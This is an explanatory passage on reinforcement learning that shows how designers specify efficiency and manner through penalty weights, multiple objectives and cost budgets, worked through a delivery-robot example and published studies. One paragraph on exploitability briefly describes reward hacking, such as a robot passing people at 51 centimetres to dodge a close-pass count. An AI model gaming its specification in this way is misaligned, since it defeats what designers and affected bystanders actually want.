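# Specifying path quality through constraints, multiple objectives or demonstrations

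## What does a reward for reaching the goal leave out?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores what just happened. The surroundings then change and the cycle repeats. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, walking robots and language models. The designer needs little expertise. Roy's doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), compares the reward to the score in a game and points out that the person who writes it only has to rate solutions, not find them. This made it possible for a program to surpass the best human Go player in 2016.

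The same freedom causes trouble when the designer cares about more than the result. An agent will reach its goal in whatever way scores well, and a reward for arriving doesn't measure how much energy the agent used, how smoothly it moved or whom it disturbed on the way. The designer has to specify those things separately.

### Policies, episodes and returns

A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a probability for each possible action. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, such as a game, a trip or an answer to a question. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Most environments involve chance, and often the policy does too, so the same policy can produce different returns in different episodes. Training therefore aims to maximize the expected return, which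 is the average over many episodes.

Most algorithms also discount, which means that later rewards count for less. If an episode lasts T steps and the agent receives rewards r₁, r₂ and so on up to r_T, the discounted return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(T−1) r_T

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 there is no discounting. At γ = 0.999 a reward a thousand steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

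### How a terminal reward ranks paths

A terminal reward arrives only at the end of an episode and depends only on the outcome. In the simplest case, it is +1 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing. Without discounting, every path that reaches the goal has a return of 1, and a policy's expected return is its probability of success. Two policies that always reach the goal therefore have the same expected return, even if one takes ten times as long. Since the reward doesn't favor the faster policy, which one the algorithm learns depends on chance factors such as the network's initial weights and the first successful path found during exploration.

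Discounting breaks the tie between paths that reach the goal, but only according to how long they take. With γ = 0.999, arriving at step 100 is worth 0.906 and arriving at step 200 is worth 0.819, so the faster path's return is only about a tenth higher. Discounting also sets a trade-off between speed and success that nobody chose. A policy that takes 100 steps and fails one time in twenty has an expected return of 0.860, which is higher than that of a policy that takes 200 steps and never fails. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) treats discounting in episodic tasks as an aid to the learning algorithm rather than part of the task itself. On that view, the time pressure is a side effect. Discounting still ignores energy, noise and comfort, so two paths of equal length tie even if they differ in these respects. Favouring speed can also lead to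 a worse path if the quickest way goes through a crowd.

### Efficiency and manner

Path quality is how well the agent reached the goal, which includes both efficiency and manner. Efficiency depends on how much time, energy or, for a language model, tokens (the word fragments the model reads and writes) the agent used. Someone who boils a full kettle for one cup of tea gets the tea but wastes electricity. Manner is how the agent behaved on the way, including how smoothly and carefully it acted and in what style. A driver who brakes hard at every light can get a passenger there on time but make them feel sick.

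Efficiency is easier to specify than manner because it can be measured in seconds, joules or tokens, and fewer is better if all else is equal. Some aspects of manner can also be counted, such as how many times a robot brushes past somebody. But people would struggle to write a formula for a natural gait or a courteous answer, even though they recognise both.

An agent gives no value to anything the designer leaves out of its reward. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward that counts progress towards the destination but not the passenger's comfort, so the car may learn to accelerate violently. They list eight things that matter in driving, including fuel, wear on the vehicle, obedience to the law and effects on people outside the car, and a reward for arrival covers only one of the eight. Roy explains that such gaps are hard to avoid because designers picture particular situations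 in which their reward encourages the right behaviour, while the agent, exploring a large environment, runs into situations they never pictured.

Path quality, as the term is used here, consists of features that the designer would still want if they did nothing for success at the task. Low fuel use is one example, since somebody pays for the fuel whether or not saving it helps the car to arrive. Designers also often reward features they don't want for their own sake, as hints to speed up learning, a practice known as reward shaping. Of 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 clearly did this, with bonuses or penalties for such things as staying near the centre of the lane. Such hints can backfire. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

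### The delivery robot

For example, suppose a delivery robot chooses one of three options at the start of each shift, and each shift is one episode. Route A allows the most deliveries but goes through crowds. Route B is quieter but allows fewer deliveries. In option C, the robot stays at the dock. A close pass is any moment when the robot comes within, say, half a metre of a person.

| Route | Earnings per shift | Close passes per shift |
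|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 5 |
| C (dock) | 0 | 0 |

A robot whose reward consists of its earnings will take route A, and the ten close passes will not affect its choice at all. The usual first repair is to subtract a penalty w for each close pass:

adjusted return = earnings − w × close passes

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward for a video-game character in the same form. The character has to reach a goal while looking at a marker, staying off lava and not running out of energy, and each lapse subtracts its own weight from the reward. According to the paper, the agent ignores these requirements if the weights are too low and is distracted from the task if they are too high.

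The delivery robot can go wrong in both ways. With the penalty set at w = 0.5, route A is worth 5, route B 1.5 and staying at the dock 0, so the robot still drives through the crowd. With w = 2, the values are −10, −6 and 0, so it never leaves the dock.

Setting w to 0.5 means that one unit of earnings offsets two close passes, and few designers have a considered opinion on whether it should. It is also unclear whose opinion should count, since a pedestrian would choose a higher w than a shop waiting for its parcels. Knox and colleagues looked for research on how to measure whether a reward matches the interests of the people it affects, and found none.

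Published rewards suggest that guesses can be badly off. For nine driving papers, Knox and colleagues calculated the undiscounted return of two imaginary trips: in one the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return. They then asked how often a car could crash, among otherwise successful trips, before staying parked became the better choice. If a trip succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash, the break-even point is the p that satisfies

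return(parked) = p × return(success) + (1 − p) × return(crash)

Under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car would count as acceptable even if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as the estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply, but they do apply to the other eight.

One argument for keeping the penalty low is that a car that has barely begun to learn crashes constantly, so under a heavy penalty it may learn that its best option is not to move, much as the delivery robot does at w = 2. Knox and colleagues accept that this happens, but answer that the designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Both methods help the car learn, but the designer still has to work out what the true value is.

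### Does the right reward exist, and can anyone write it?

Designers who search for the right penalty assume that one number can express everything they want. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, stated this assumption as the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal or purpose can be treated as maximising the expected sum of a scalar (single-number) signal. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) remarks that whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) and Skalse and Abate's *The Reward Hypothesis is False* both argue against it.

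Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to hold for it to be true. They start from a designer's preferences between histories, that is, complete records of what happened, and between gambles over histories. Four of their conditions are the classical axioms of expected utility:

- Completeness: the designer can compare any two options, if only to be indifferent between them.
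- Transitivity: the preferences do not run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, does not change which of the two is better.
- Continuity: if one option lies between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as the option in the middle.

These four conditions guarantee a scalar score for whole histories, and one could reward the agent with the change in that score at every step. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, which no machine with limited memory can track indefinitely. A fifth condition solves this by requiring that adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their values by a factor that depends only on that step. When all five conditions hold, maximising the discounted sum of some reward that depends only on the latest experience reproduces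 the designer's preferences, though the discount factor may vary from step to step. No such reward exists if any of the conditions fails.

This establishes when a suitable scalar reward exists, but not that a designer can write it down. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) illustrates the difference with a short argument. Suppose the agent should follow a particular policy that always takes the same action in the same state. A suitable reward exists, since the agent can receive +1 whenever it does what the policy would do and −1 otherwise. But to write this reward, the designer must already know the right action in every state, which would make reinforcement learning unnecessary. This knowledge is easy to supply when the robot only chooses among three routes, because the designer can reward it for choosing B, but a real robot faces a new decision at every kerb and pushchair.

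Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that builds the reward from the preferences, but it requires those preferences as input. They also discuss a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Its designer may have coherent preferences and still be unable to say how many minutes of delay a slightly safer trip is worth. Roy and colleagues conclude that even if every task has a scalar reward, nothing ensures that the reward has a simple form, and for behaviour that has many aspects it may be too complicated for human intuition.

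### Three alternatives and how to compare them

Designers have three main ways to add path quality to a task.

- A weighted sum of objectives treats earnings, close passes, energy and so on as separate quantities and combines them with chosen weights, which makes the single penalty w its simplest case.
- Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the unwanted feature as a separate number, the cost, and looks for the highest return among the policies whose expected cost stays within a budget that the designer sets.
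- Learning from people replaces the formula with examples, either demonstrations of the desired style or judgements about which of two behaviours is better.

Three questions matter in choosing between them. One is how much adjustment, retraining and data collection it takes before the agent behaves acceptably. This tuning burden can be heavy. Eight of the driving teams in the review by Knox and colleagues described how they chose their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until they were satisfied with the car's driving. Roy and colleagues spent hundreds of training runs on grid searches over penalty weights. Someone also has to set budgets and collect demonstrations, so methods that use them may change the work without reducing it.

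Exploitability is how easily an agent can score well while behaving in a way the designer would reject. A walking robot, for example, might move by vibrating its legs. The delivery robot could always pass people at 51 centimetres without registering a close pass. Researchers often call this reward hacking, but Knox and colleagues think the term is unfair to the agent, because it has correctly optimised a flawed specification.

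A guarantee is something a designer can know about the trained policy, given certain assumptions. Roy and colleagues note that current deep reinforcement learning algorithms may fail to find the best policy even when the reward is correct, so a theorem about the best policy may not apply to the one that training produces. A limit on the average number of close passes per shift still allows some shifts with far more, and a limit that holds only after training doesn't protect the people the robot meets while it is learning.

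## What can a weighted sum of objectives express?

Subtracting w for every close pass turns the delivery robot's earnings and close passes into a single number. Multi-objective reinforcement learning starts one step earlier and keeps them apart. The environment returns a list of rewards at each step, one for each objective, so the return is a list too. With K objectives, the vector-valued return of a policy π is

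J(π) = (J₁(π), J₂(π), …, J_K(π))

where J_k(π) is the expected return on objective k alone. By convention more is better on every objective, so close passes enter with a minus sign. Route A has the return (10, −10), route B has (4, −5) and the dock has (0, 0).

A list of returns, one for each objective, is harder to rank than a single number. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park and Sung, 2025) defines the Pareto front as the set of returns that no other policy's return dominates. None of the three routes dominates another, because higher earnings always come with more close passes, so all three are on the front, provided the robot has to pick one route and stick to it.

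Linear scalarisation multiplies each objective's return by a weight and adds up the results, as the penalty w does for earnings and close passes.

### Fixed weights give an ordinary reward

A designer who fixes the weights before training gains no expressive power from having several objectives. The weighted sum of the expected returns equals the expected return of the weighted sum:

w₁J₁(π) + … + w_K J_K(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ (w₁r₁,ₜ + … + w_K r_K,ₜ) ]

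The right-hand side is the usual objective for an agent with the single reward w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K, so the agent still maximises one number. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, accepts this, citing Skalse and Abate, but adds that separate objectives often work better in practice because they make the reward easier to specify.

To gain anything further, the designer has to keep the objectives separate for longer. The designer can train many policies and choose one after seeing how they behave, or train an agent that accepts new weights later. The designer can also combine the objectives with a non-linear utility function, in which the value of one more close pass depends on how many there have already been. The delivery robot's behaviour as w changes shows why a designer might want these options.

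### Why no weight selects route B

If the score is earnings − w × close passes, route A scores 10 − 10w, route B scores 4 − 5w and the dock scores 0. Route A is best for any w below 1, and the dock is best for any w above 1. Route B beats the dock only if w is below 0.8 and beats route A only if w is above 1.2, so no value of w makes it the best choice.

On a graph of earnings against close passes, the straight line from the dock to route A reaches earnings of 5 at five close passes. Route B also has five close passes but earns only 4, so it lies below the line. A weighted sum always picks a point on the outer edge of the plotted routes, so it never picks B. Park and Sung call the returns that are best under some set of weights the convex coverage set. Route B is on the Pareto front but outside that set.

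A designer who wanted the quiet route could not get it by adjusting w, however carefully, because the robot would switch directly from the crowd route to the dock route.

### Mixing the routes

But the robot doesn't have to take the same route every shift. If it tosses a coin before each shift, taking route A on heads and staying at the dock on tails, it averages 5 in earnings and 5 close passes, which dominates route B. Taking route A on 40% of shifts and staying at the dock on the rest also dominates B, because it matches B's earnings of 4 with only 4 close passes. So B is no longer on the front once the robot can randomise.

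Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of this for problems with finitely many states and actions, an infinite horizon and discounted rewards. They showed that the set of expected returns is convex for policies that choose actions with probabilities depending only on the current state. This means that every point on the straight line between two achievable returns is also achievable. Every policy on the Pareto front is therefore optimal for some choice of non-negative weights. Researchers had believed for more than a decade that the set was irregularly shaped, which was the main reason for thinking that weighted sums could not reach the whole front. The convexity also follows from older results on constrained decision problems, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge.

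But a weight that makes a policy optimal may make many others optimal too. At w = 1, taking route A on a fraction p of shifts is worth 10p − 10p = 0 for every p. The coin toss ties with going through the crowd every day and with never leaving the dock, so the weight doesn't specify which of these the designer wants.

Lu and colleagues think this explains why algorithms based on weighted sums find so few of the policies on the front. Most of these algorithms favour deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state and can only reach the corners of the convex set. Almost every choice of weights selects a corner anyway. A mixture is optimal only at exact weights, which the designer doesn't know, and a tiny numerical error would be enough to miss them. Even with the right weights, the algorithm would return an arbitrary one of the tied mixtures.

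Their remedy is to add to every reward a bonus for spreading probability across actions. The bonus is the entropy of the policy's choice, a measure of how random it is, multiplied by a strength α. This rounds off the flat edges of the set, so each choice of weights has a single best return, and a small change in the weights changes that return only slightly. With α = 0.5 and one decision per shift, the delivery robot at w = 1 would choose route A and the dock 47% of the time each and route B 6% of the time. At w = 0.9 it would choose A 84% of the time, the dock 11% and B 4%. Adjusting the weight now changes the robot's behaviour gradually, but the robot sometimes takes route B when a mixture of the other two would do better.

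Lu and colleagues built CAPQL, an algorithm based on this idea, and tested it on four simulated robots, splitting each robot's usual reward into its components. They trained each method five times and scored it on randomly drawn weights. CAPQL did better than two earlier weighted-sum algorithms on all four robots, and its results varied far less between runs than its closest competitor's. All the weights were fairly close to equal, so the experiment provides little evidence about preferences that strongly favor one objective. They also varied α from 0.02 to 0.8 on a one-legged hopping robot. Higher values made learning faster and steadier, but final performance fell at 0.8.

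### The utility of the average and the average of the utility

The coin toss gives an average of five close passes per shift, but half the shifts have ten and the other half have none. Whether this is better than route B depends on whether the designer cares about the long-run average or about what happens on each shift.

Suppose that close passes become more annoying as they pile up, so the designer adopts the utility

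utility = earnings − 0.1 × (close passes)²

The designer can apply this formula to a policy's average earnings and average close passes, or apply it to each shift and then average the results.

| Policy | Utility of the average | Average of the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always route A | 0 | 0 |
| Always route B | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Always the dock | 0 | 0 |
| Route A or the dock, by coin toss | 2.5 | 0 |

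For the coin toss, the utility of the average is 5 − 0.1 × 25 = 2.5, the highest any policy can reach. But each shift has a utility of 0, whether the robot spends it in the crowd or at the dock, so the average of the utility is 0 and route B scores highest. If the utility were linear, the two columns would be identical.

The choice also affects training. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) note that when the agent makes a single decision, some deterministic policy always maximises the average of the utility, as route B does here. Maximising the utility of the average may require randomness, and is harder because individual samples give biased estimates. With the coin toss, for example, the squared penalty is 10 on half the shifts and 0 on the rest. Averaging these gives 5, but the correct penalty for an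 average of five close passes is 2.5.

*Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends Pareto optimality to the whole distribution of returns. Under this approach, a driving policy that is always slightly uncomfortable need not be equivalent to one that is usually smooth but occasionally violent.

Two other non-linear utilities are common. Chebyshev scalarisation starts from an ideal point, such as earnings of 10 with no close passes, and looks for the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from it is smallest. With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 10 for route A, 6 for route B and 10 for the dock, so Chebyshev scalarisation can pick B where a weighted sum can't. (If only averages matter, the coin toss is better still, at 5.) *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi,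 Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for a weighted Chebyshev objective. With suitable learning rates, it needs at most roughly on the order of 1/ε² samples, where ε is the permitted error, to reach a Pareto-stationary policy, which is one that no small change can improve on every objective at once. Such a policy may still be some distance from the Pareto front.

Max-min utility depends only on the objective that is doing worst. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) turns maximising it into a search over weights. The algorithm finds the best achievable weighted return for each set of weights, and looks for the weights that make this best return as low as possible. The best return is a convex function of the weights, so the search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. For the delivery robot, let quietness be 10 minus the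 number of close passes, so that A scores (10, 0), B scores (4, 5) and the dock scores (0, 10). With a weight v on earnings and 1 − v on quietness, the best weighted return is the larger of 10v and 10(1 − v), which is lowest at v = 0.5, the same tie as before. The policy that solves the max-min problem is the coin toss, which scores 5 on both objectives. The search finds the weights, so the designer doesn't choose them. Cost budgets similarly use Lagrange multipliers, which are weights that an algorithm sets.

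The formula for combining objectives doesn't always matter much in practice. Williams trained language models with seven such formulas, including a weighted sum and a worst-case rule, and could not distinguish the differences between their results from noise.

### The dispute over scalar reward

Researchers have also disagreed about whether one number is enough for intelligence in general. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) proposed that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of a scalar reward. They argued that such a reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regard multi-objective learning as a method for special cases that is unlikely to generalise, and prefer to solve the general problem.

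Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that vector rewards are the general case, rather than scalar rewards as Silver and colleagues had claimed. A scalar reward is a vector with one entry, so a method that can handle any number of rewards can also handle one, but the reverse isn't true.

They also argue that linear weights can't reach solutions in a dent of the Pareto front, such as route B. Lu and colleagues' result weakens this argument, because a mixture will do better than B if only the averages matter. The argument still applies if the agent can't randomise, or if each episode matters in its own right. In the second case, though, a scalar reward can express the preference, as long as it isn't a weighted sum of earnings and close passes. A robot that receives the average-of-utility values from the table (0 for route A, 1.5 for B and 0 for the dock) will choose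 B.

Another of their examples is lexicographic preference, in which one objective takes absolute priority and the others only break ties. Suppose the designer wants the fewest close passes possible and considers earnings only if two policies are equal on that. With a penalty of w = 100 per close pass, a policy with 0.001 more close passes per shift and one more unit of earnings would still score higher, because the added penalty is only 0.1. Any finite w allows some such exchange. If there are only a few options, a large enough w will still select the right one, so the difference may not show in the robot's behaviour.

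Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that animals couldn't combine pain and hunger in one signal, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. This is evidence about how animals work, but it doesn't show that a scalar reward would fail, since Silver and colleagues say a scalar can represent trade-offs over time.

Skalse and Abate prove that some multi-objective tasks have no equivalent scalar reward. In the table above, for example, only the coin toss maximises the utility of the average. Under a scalar reward for the chosen route, the coin toss is worth the average of route A and the dock, so it can be optimal only if both of them are too. The designer's preference breaks the independence condition listed by Bowling and colleagues, because a mix of two equally good options is better than either.

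*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) identifies further limits on rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Suppose the delivery robot goes through two corridors on every trip, and the designer wants it to keep to the same side in both but doesn't mind which. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for keeping left and right in the first corridor, and L₂ and R₂ those for the second. Both consistent policies should be optimal, so L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂ must both equal the highest total, M. The two inconsistent policies earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. Together these four rewards add up to 2M, so at least one inconsistent policy must earn M or more, and the reward can't make both suboptimal. Recording in the state which side the robot took in the first corridor solves the problem, because the reward in the second can then depend on it.

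Silver and colleagues are right about more cases than the geometry of weighted sums suggests, but their hypothesis fails for strict priorities, for preferences over averages and for some patterns of behaviour when the state has no memory. For an engineer, Vamplew and colleagues' most useful argument is probably that keeping objectives separate makes it easier to adapt when the weights change. At w = 1, a shift on route A and a shift at the dock both score 0. A robot that has recorded only these scores can't work out what they would be at w = 0.5, but one that has recorded earnings and close passes separately can recalculate them immediately.

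### Training many policies and choosing afterwards

If the designer doesn't know the right weights in advance, the agent can learn policies for a range of trade-offs, which researchers call multi-policy learning. An outer-loop method trains one policy for each set of weights. An inner-loop method changes the learning algorithm so that a single run produces many policies. Some recent methods train one neural network that takes the objective weights as an input, so a user can change them without retraining.

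Someone then has to choose among the policies. Park and Sung observe that researchers have paid far less attention to this step than to learning, and usually assume that the user will supply the weights. They also note that most benchmarks have only two to four objectives. Covering every possible preference gets exponentially harder as objectives are added, so they compress a long list of rewards into a shorter one and train on that. They prove that if each compressed reward is a weighted sum of the originals, with positive weights and possibly an added constant, then any policy that is optimal for some weighting of the compressed rewards is on the original Pareto front. They tested the method with up to sixteen objectives. Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, instead learn a set of policies that are fair across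 objectives, using welfare functions as the utility.

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared outer-loop and inner-loop learning. Their first environment was a version of Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid in which a submarine searches for one of ten treasures and loses a point for every step. The more valuable treasures are further away. The front in their version has a dent, so a weighted sum can select only the extremes. For the outer loop, they ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm, with 11 sets of weights, first using linear scalarisation and then Chebyshev scalarisation. The inner-loop method was Pareto Q-learning, which needs no weights because it stores the policies that no other dominates. They averaged the results over ten trials.

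| Method | Solutions found (of 10) | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Linear weights | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| True front | 10 | 801.84 |

Hypervolume, a common score for these algorithms, is the size of the region of outcomes that the solutions dominate, measured from a fixed reference point. It can reveal little about which solutions an algorithm found. In the table, linear weights found only the nearest and the furthest treasure but still got 97% of the maximum hypervolume.

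The missing solutions also matter less if the submarine can randomise. One treasure that the linear method missed has a discounted value of 6.78 and a discounted time penalty of 7.46. If the submarine goes for the furthest treasure 85% of the time and the nearest one otherwise, the average time penalty is the same, but the average treasure is worth about 15.9. However, a user who wants every trip to take roughly the same time would not accept this.

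Chebyshev scalarisation should have been able to reach the treasures in the concave part of the Pareto front, but it had only one of them at the end of training. Shah and Jeewa observed that both scalarised methods found solutions during training and then lost them, so the scalarisation formula was not the only problem.

Their second environment, Four-Room, has three objectives and an unknown true front. This time linear weights did better, with a hypervolume of 71.38 against 49 for Chebyshev. The 64 sets of weights produced only 12 distinct solutions for the linear method and 9 for Chebyshev according to the results table, or 14 and 11 according to the text. By either count, most training runs added no new solution. Shah and Jeewa conclude that researchers should move to inner-loop methods, but their evidence for this comes only from Deep Sea Treasure. They couldn't run Pareto Q-learning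 in Four-Room because it stores values for every state and action, and the environment was too large.

### Limiting each objective's influence

Another drawback of weights is that they depend on units. If a designer sets w = 0.5 with earnings in pounds and the software later reports them in pence, the earnings figure becomes a hundred times larger and the penalty hardly affects the total. If energy is in kilowatt-hours and motor effort in newtons, it is hard to say what equal weights would mean.

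Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, avoid this by combining the objectives at a different point. Their algorithm, MO-MPO, repeats the following steps:

1. For each objective k, it estimates Q_k(s, a), the return on that objective from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy.
2. For each objective, it works out how the policy would change if that objective were the only one. Good actions become more likely, but the new action probabilities have to stay within a distance ε_k of the old ones. The distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.
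3. It trains the policy network to imitate all of these improved versions at once, with a further limit on how much the network can change.

The designer expresses preferences through the limits ε_k. An objective with a larger limit can pull the policy further, and one with a limit of zero has no influence. The improved version of the policy in step 2 is

q_k(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) × exp(Q_k(s, a) / η_k)

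where the algorithm calculates the number η_k from the limit ε_k. Suppose someone multiplies all the rewards for objective k by 20. Q_k becomes 20 times larger, but so does the η_k that satisfies the limit. The ratio stays the same and so does q_k, which means that the switch from pounds to pence would have no effect.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues first checked this on a problem with three actions and two objectives. When the two objectives had rewards of similar size, weights and limits led to similar policies. When they multiplied the first objective's rewards by 20, the weighted-sum agent chose the best action for that objective even when its weights were meant to favour the other, while MO-MPO's choices did not change.

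They also used Deep Sea Treasure, with different treasure values from those of Shah and Jeewa. The weighted sum found eight of the ten solutions with 101 settings. MO-MPO found all ten, but with about three times as many settings, and the authors expect that better-chosen weights would also have found all ten.

The harder tests used a simulated humanoid and a simulated robot hand. The humanoid had to run fast while using little energy. The hand had to press a block or turn a dial without hitting things hard, and it also had to lift and orient a peg. In the last task, a humanoid had to copy recorded human movement. The hypervolumes below are comparable only within a row.

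| Task | Weighted sum | MO-MPO |
|---|---|---|
| Running | 6.4 million | 7.1 million |
| Running, energy penalty × 10 | 26 million | 69 million |
| Hand, pressing | 16.2 | 16.4 |
| Hand, turning | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Hand, orienting a peg | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| Copying human movement | 3.86 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.41 × 10⁻⁶ |

MO-MPO's advantage is largest where the objectives' scales differ most, which fits the theory. When the energy penalty was ten times larger, MO-MPO's policies still ran well, but the weighted-sum policies no longer did. The two methods perform equally well on the peg task, where the objectives don't conflict and have similar scales. The weighted sum does better at copying human movement, but Abdolmaleki and colleagues attribute this to policies that gave far too much or too little priority to matching joint speeds. They also report that the MO-MPO humanoid ran more naturally and that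 its feet jittered less in the copying task, though they judged this by eye.

In a task where a real robot arm had to push a peg gently into a hole, the weighted-sum policies concentrated on one objective early in training, either inserting the peg or keeping the force low. MO-MPO improved on both objectives together. This comparison is based on one MO-MPO policy and two weighted-sum policies.

MO-MPO still needs a separate run for each trade-off, and its limits don't correspond to any particular level of behaviour. Raising ε for close passes should make the delivery robot more considerate, but the designer learns how much only after training. Abdolmaleki and colleagues think this is often unavoidable, since it is hard to know beforehand how much motor effort a task will need. But a designer who does know the acceptable level, say five close passes per shift, cannot enter that number.

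## How does a cost budget specify the manner of acting?

With a cost budget, the designer can enter that number. The robot then looks for the policy with the highest earnings among those that average no more than five close passes per shift.

The formal version of this problem is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state, the action and chance. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) considers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. The controller optimises one objective and keeps each of the others within a limit.

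Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define a CMDP by adding costs C₁, …, C_m and limits d₁, …, d_m to an ordinary task. The environment returns each cost at every step, just as it returns the reward. The expected cost of a policy π is

J_Cᵢ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

A policy is feasible if J_Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every cost, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return J(π).

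If the delivery robot must commit to one route, only route B and the dock are feasible under a budget of five, and B is the better of the two because it earns 4. A budget can therefore select the route that no penalty weight could. If the robot can randomise, tossing a coin between route A and the dock is better still, because it earns 5 on average.

### Two alternating updates

The most common way to solve a CMDP is to turn it back into a single score. With one cost and a budget d, the score is

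L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

L is called the Lagrangian, and λ, which can't be negative, is the Lagrange multiplier. A policy's worst score is the lowest L that any choice of λ can give it, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest worst score. If a policy is over budget, raising λ lowers L without limit, so its worst score is minus infinity. If a policy is within budget, its worst score is its return, which it gets at λ = 0. The highest worst score therefore belongs to the policy with the highest return among those within budget.

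In practice, the algorithm alternates between two updates, a procedure that Roy and colleagues trace back to work from 1958.

1. It improves the policy while λ stays fixed. Since λd is the same for every policy, this means maximising J(π) − λJ_C(π), which is the expected return for the single reward r − λc. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do this.
2. It adjusts λ while the policy stays fixed. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(J_C(π) − d), so a downhill step of size η gives

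λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C(π) − d))

The multiplier rises in proportion to how far the cost is above the budget and falls in proportion to how far it is below. It serves the same purpose as the penalty w, but the algorithm sets its value.

### The delivery robot on a budget of five

Suppose the multiplier starts at 0.2, the step size is 0.1, and the robot switches to the best route as soon as the multiplier changes.

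| Shift | Multiplier | Score of A | Score of B | Score of dock | Choice | Over or under budget | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 8 | 3 | 0 | A | +5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | A | +5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | dock | −5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | A | +5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | dock | −5 | 0.7 |

From the second shift on, the robot alternates between the crowd and the dock. Over many shifts it averages five close passes and earnings of 5, the best result possible within the budget. Neither policy achieves this alone. If training stops when the multiplier is 0.7, the robot goes through the crowd on every shift, and if training stops at 1.2, the robot never leaves the dock. The robot would still alternate with a smaller step size, although a step size of 0.01 would bring the multiplier to within 0.05 of 1.

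### Why the solution may be a mixture

An ordinary task always has a deterministic optimal policy, but Roy and colleagues point out that a CMDP may not. In the delivery robot example, B is the best deterministic policy within the budget, but the robot earns more if it goes over budget on some shifts and stays under it on others.

An optimal policy needs little randomness. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with K limits on long-run average costs, some optimal policy randomises in at most K states. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that no deterministic policy can leave the agent stuck in one of several separate parts of the environment. For discounted returns, *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* shows that with M limits, an optimal policy needs at most M more actions than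 a deterministic policy uses. The delivery robot has one limit, and its coin toss uses two actions where a deterministic policy would use one.

A fixed multiplier may also fail to recover the solution because of this need for randomness. Once λ is fixed, the task is an ordinary one with reward r − λc, so some deterministic policy is optimal, and a mixture can at best tie with it. For the delivery robot, this is the tie at a weight of 1, where maximizing the reward does not favor the mixture that uses the budget exactly.

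Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with three locations. From the middle location, the agent can go left or right. At either side, it can stay or return to the middle. It has to spend at least a third of its time on each side and as much of the rest as possible in the middle. Tossing a coin at every location solves this, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each. (This takes randomness in three states for two limits, which is possible because an agent that never leaves a side location can get stuck on either side.)

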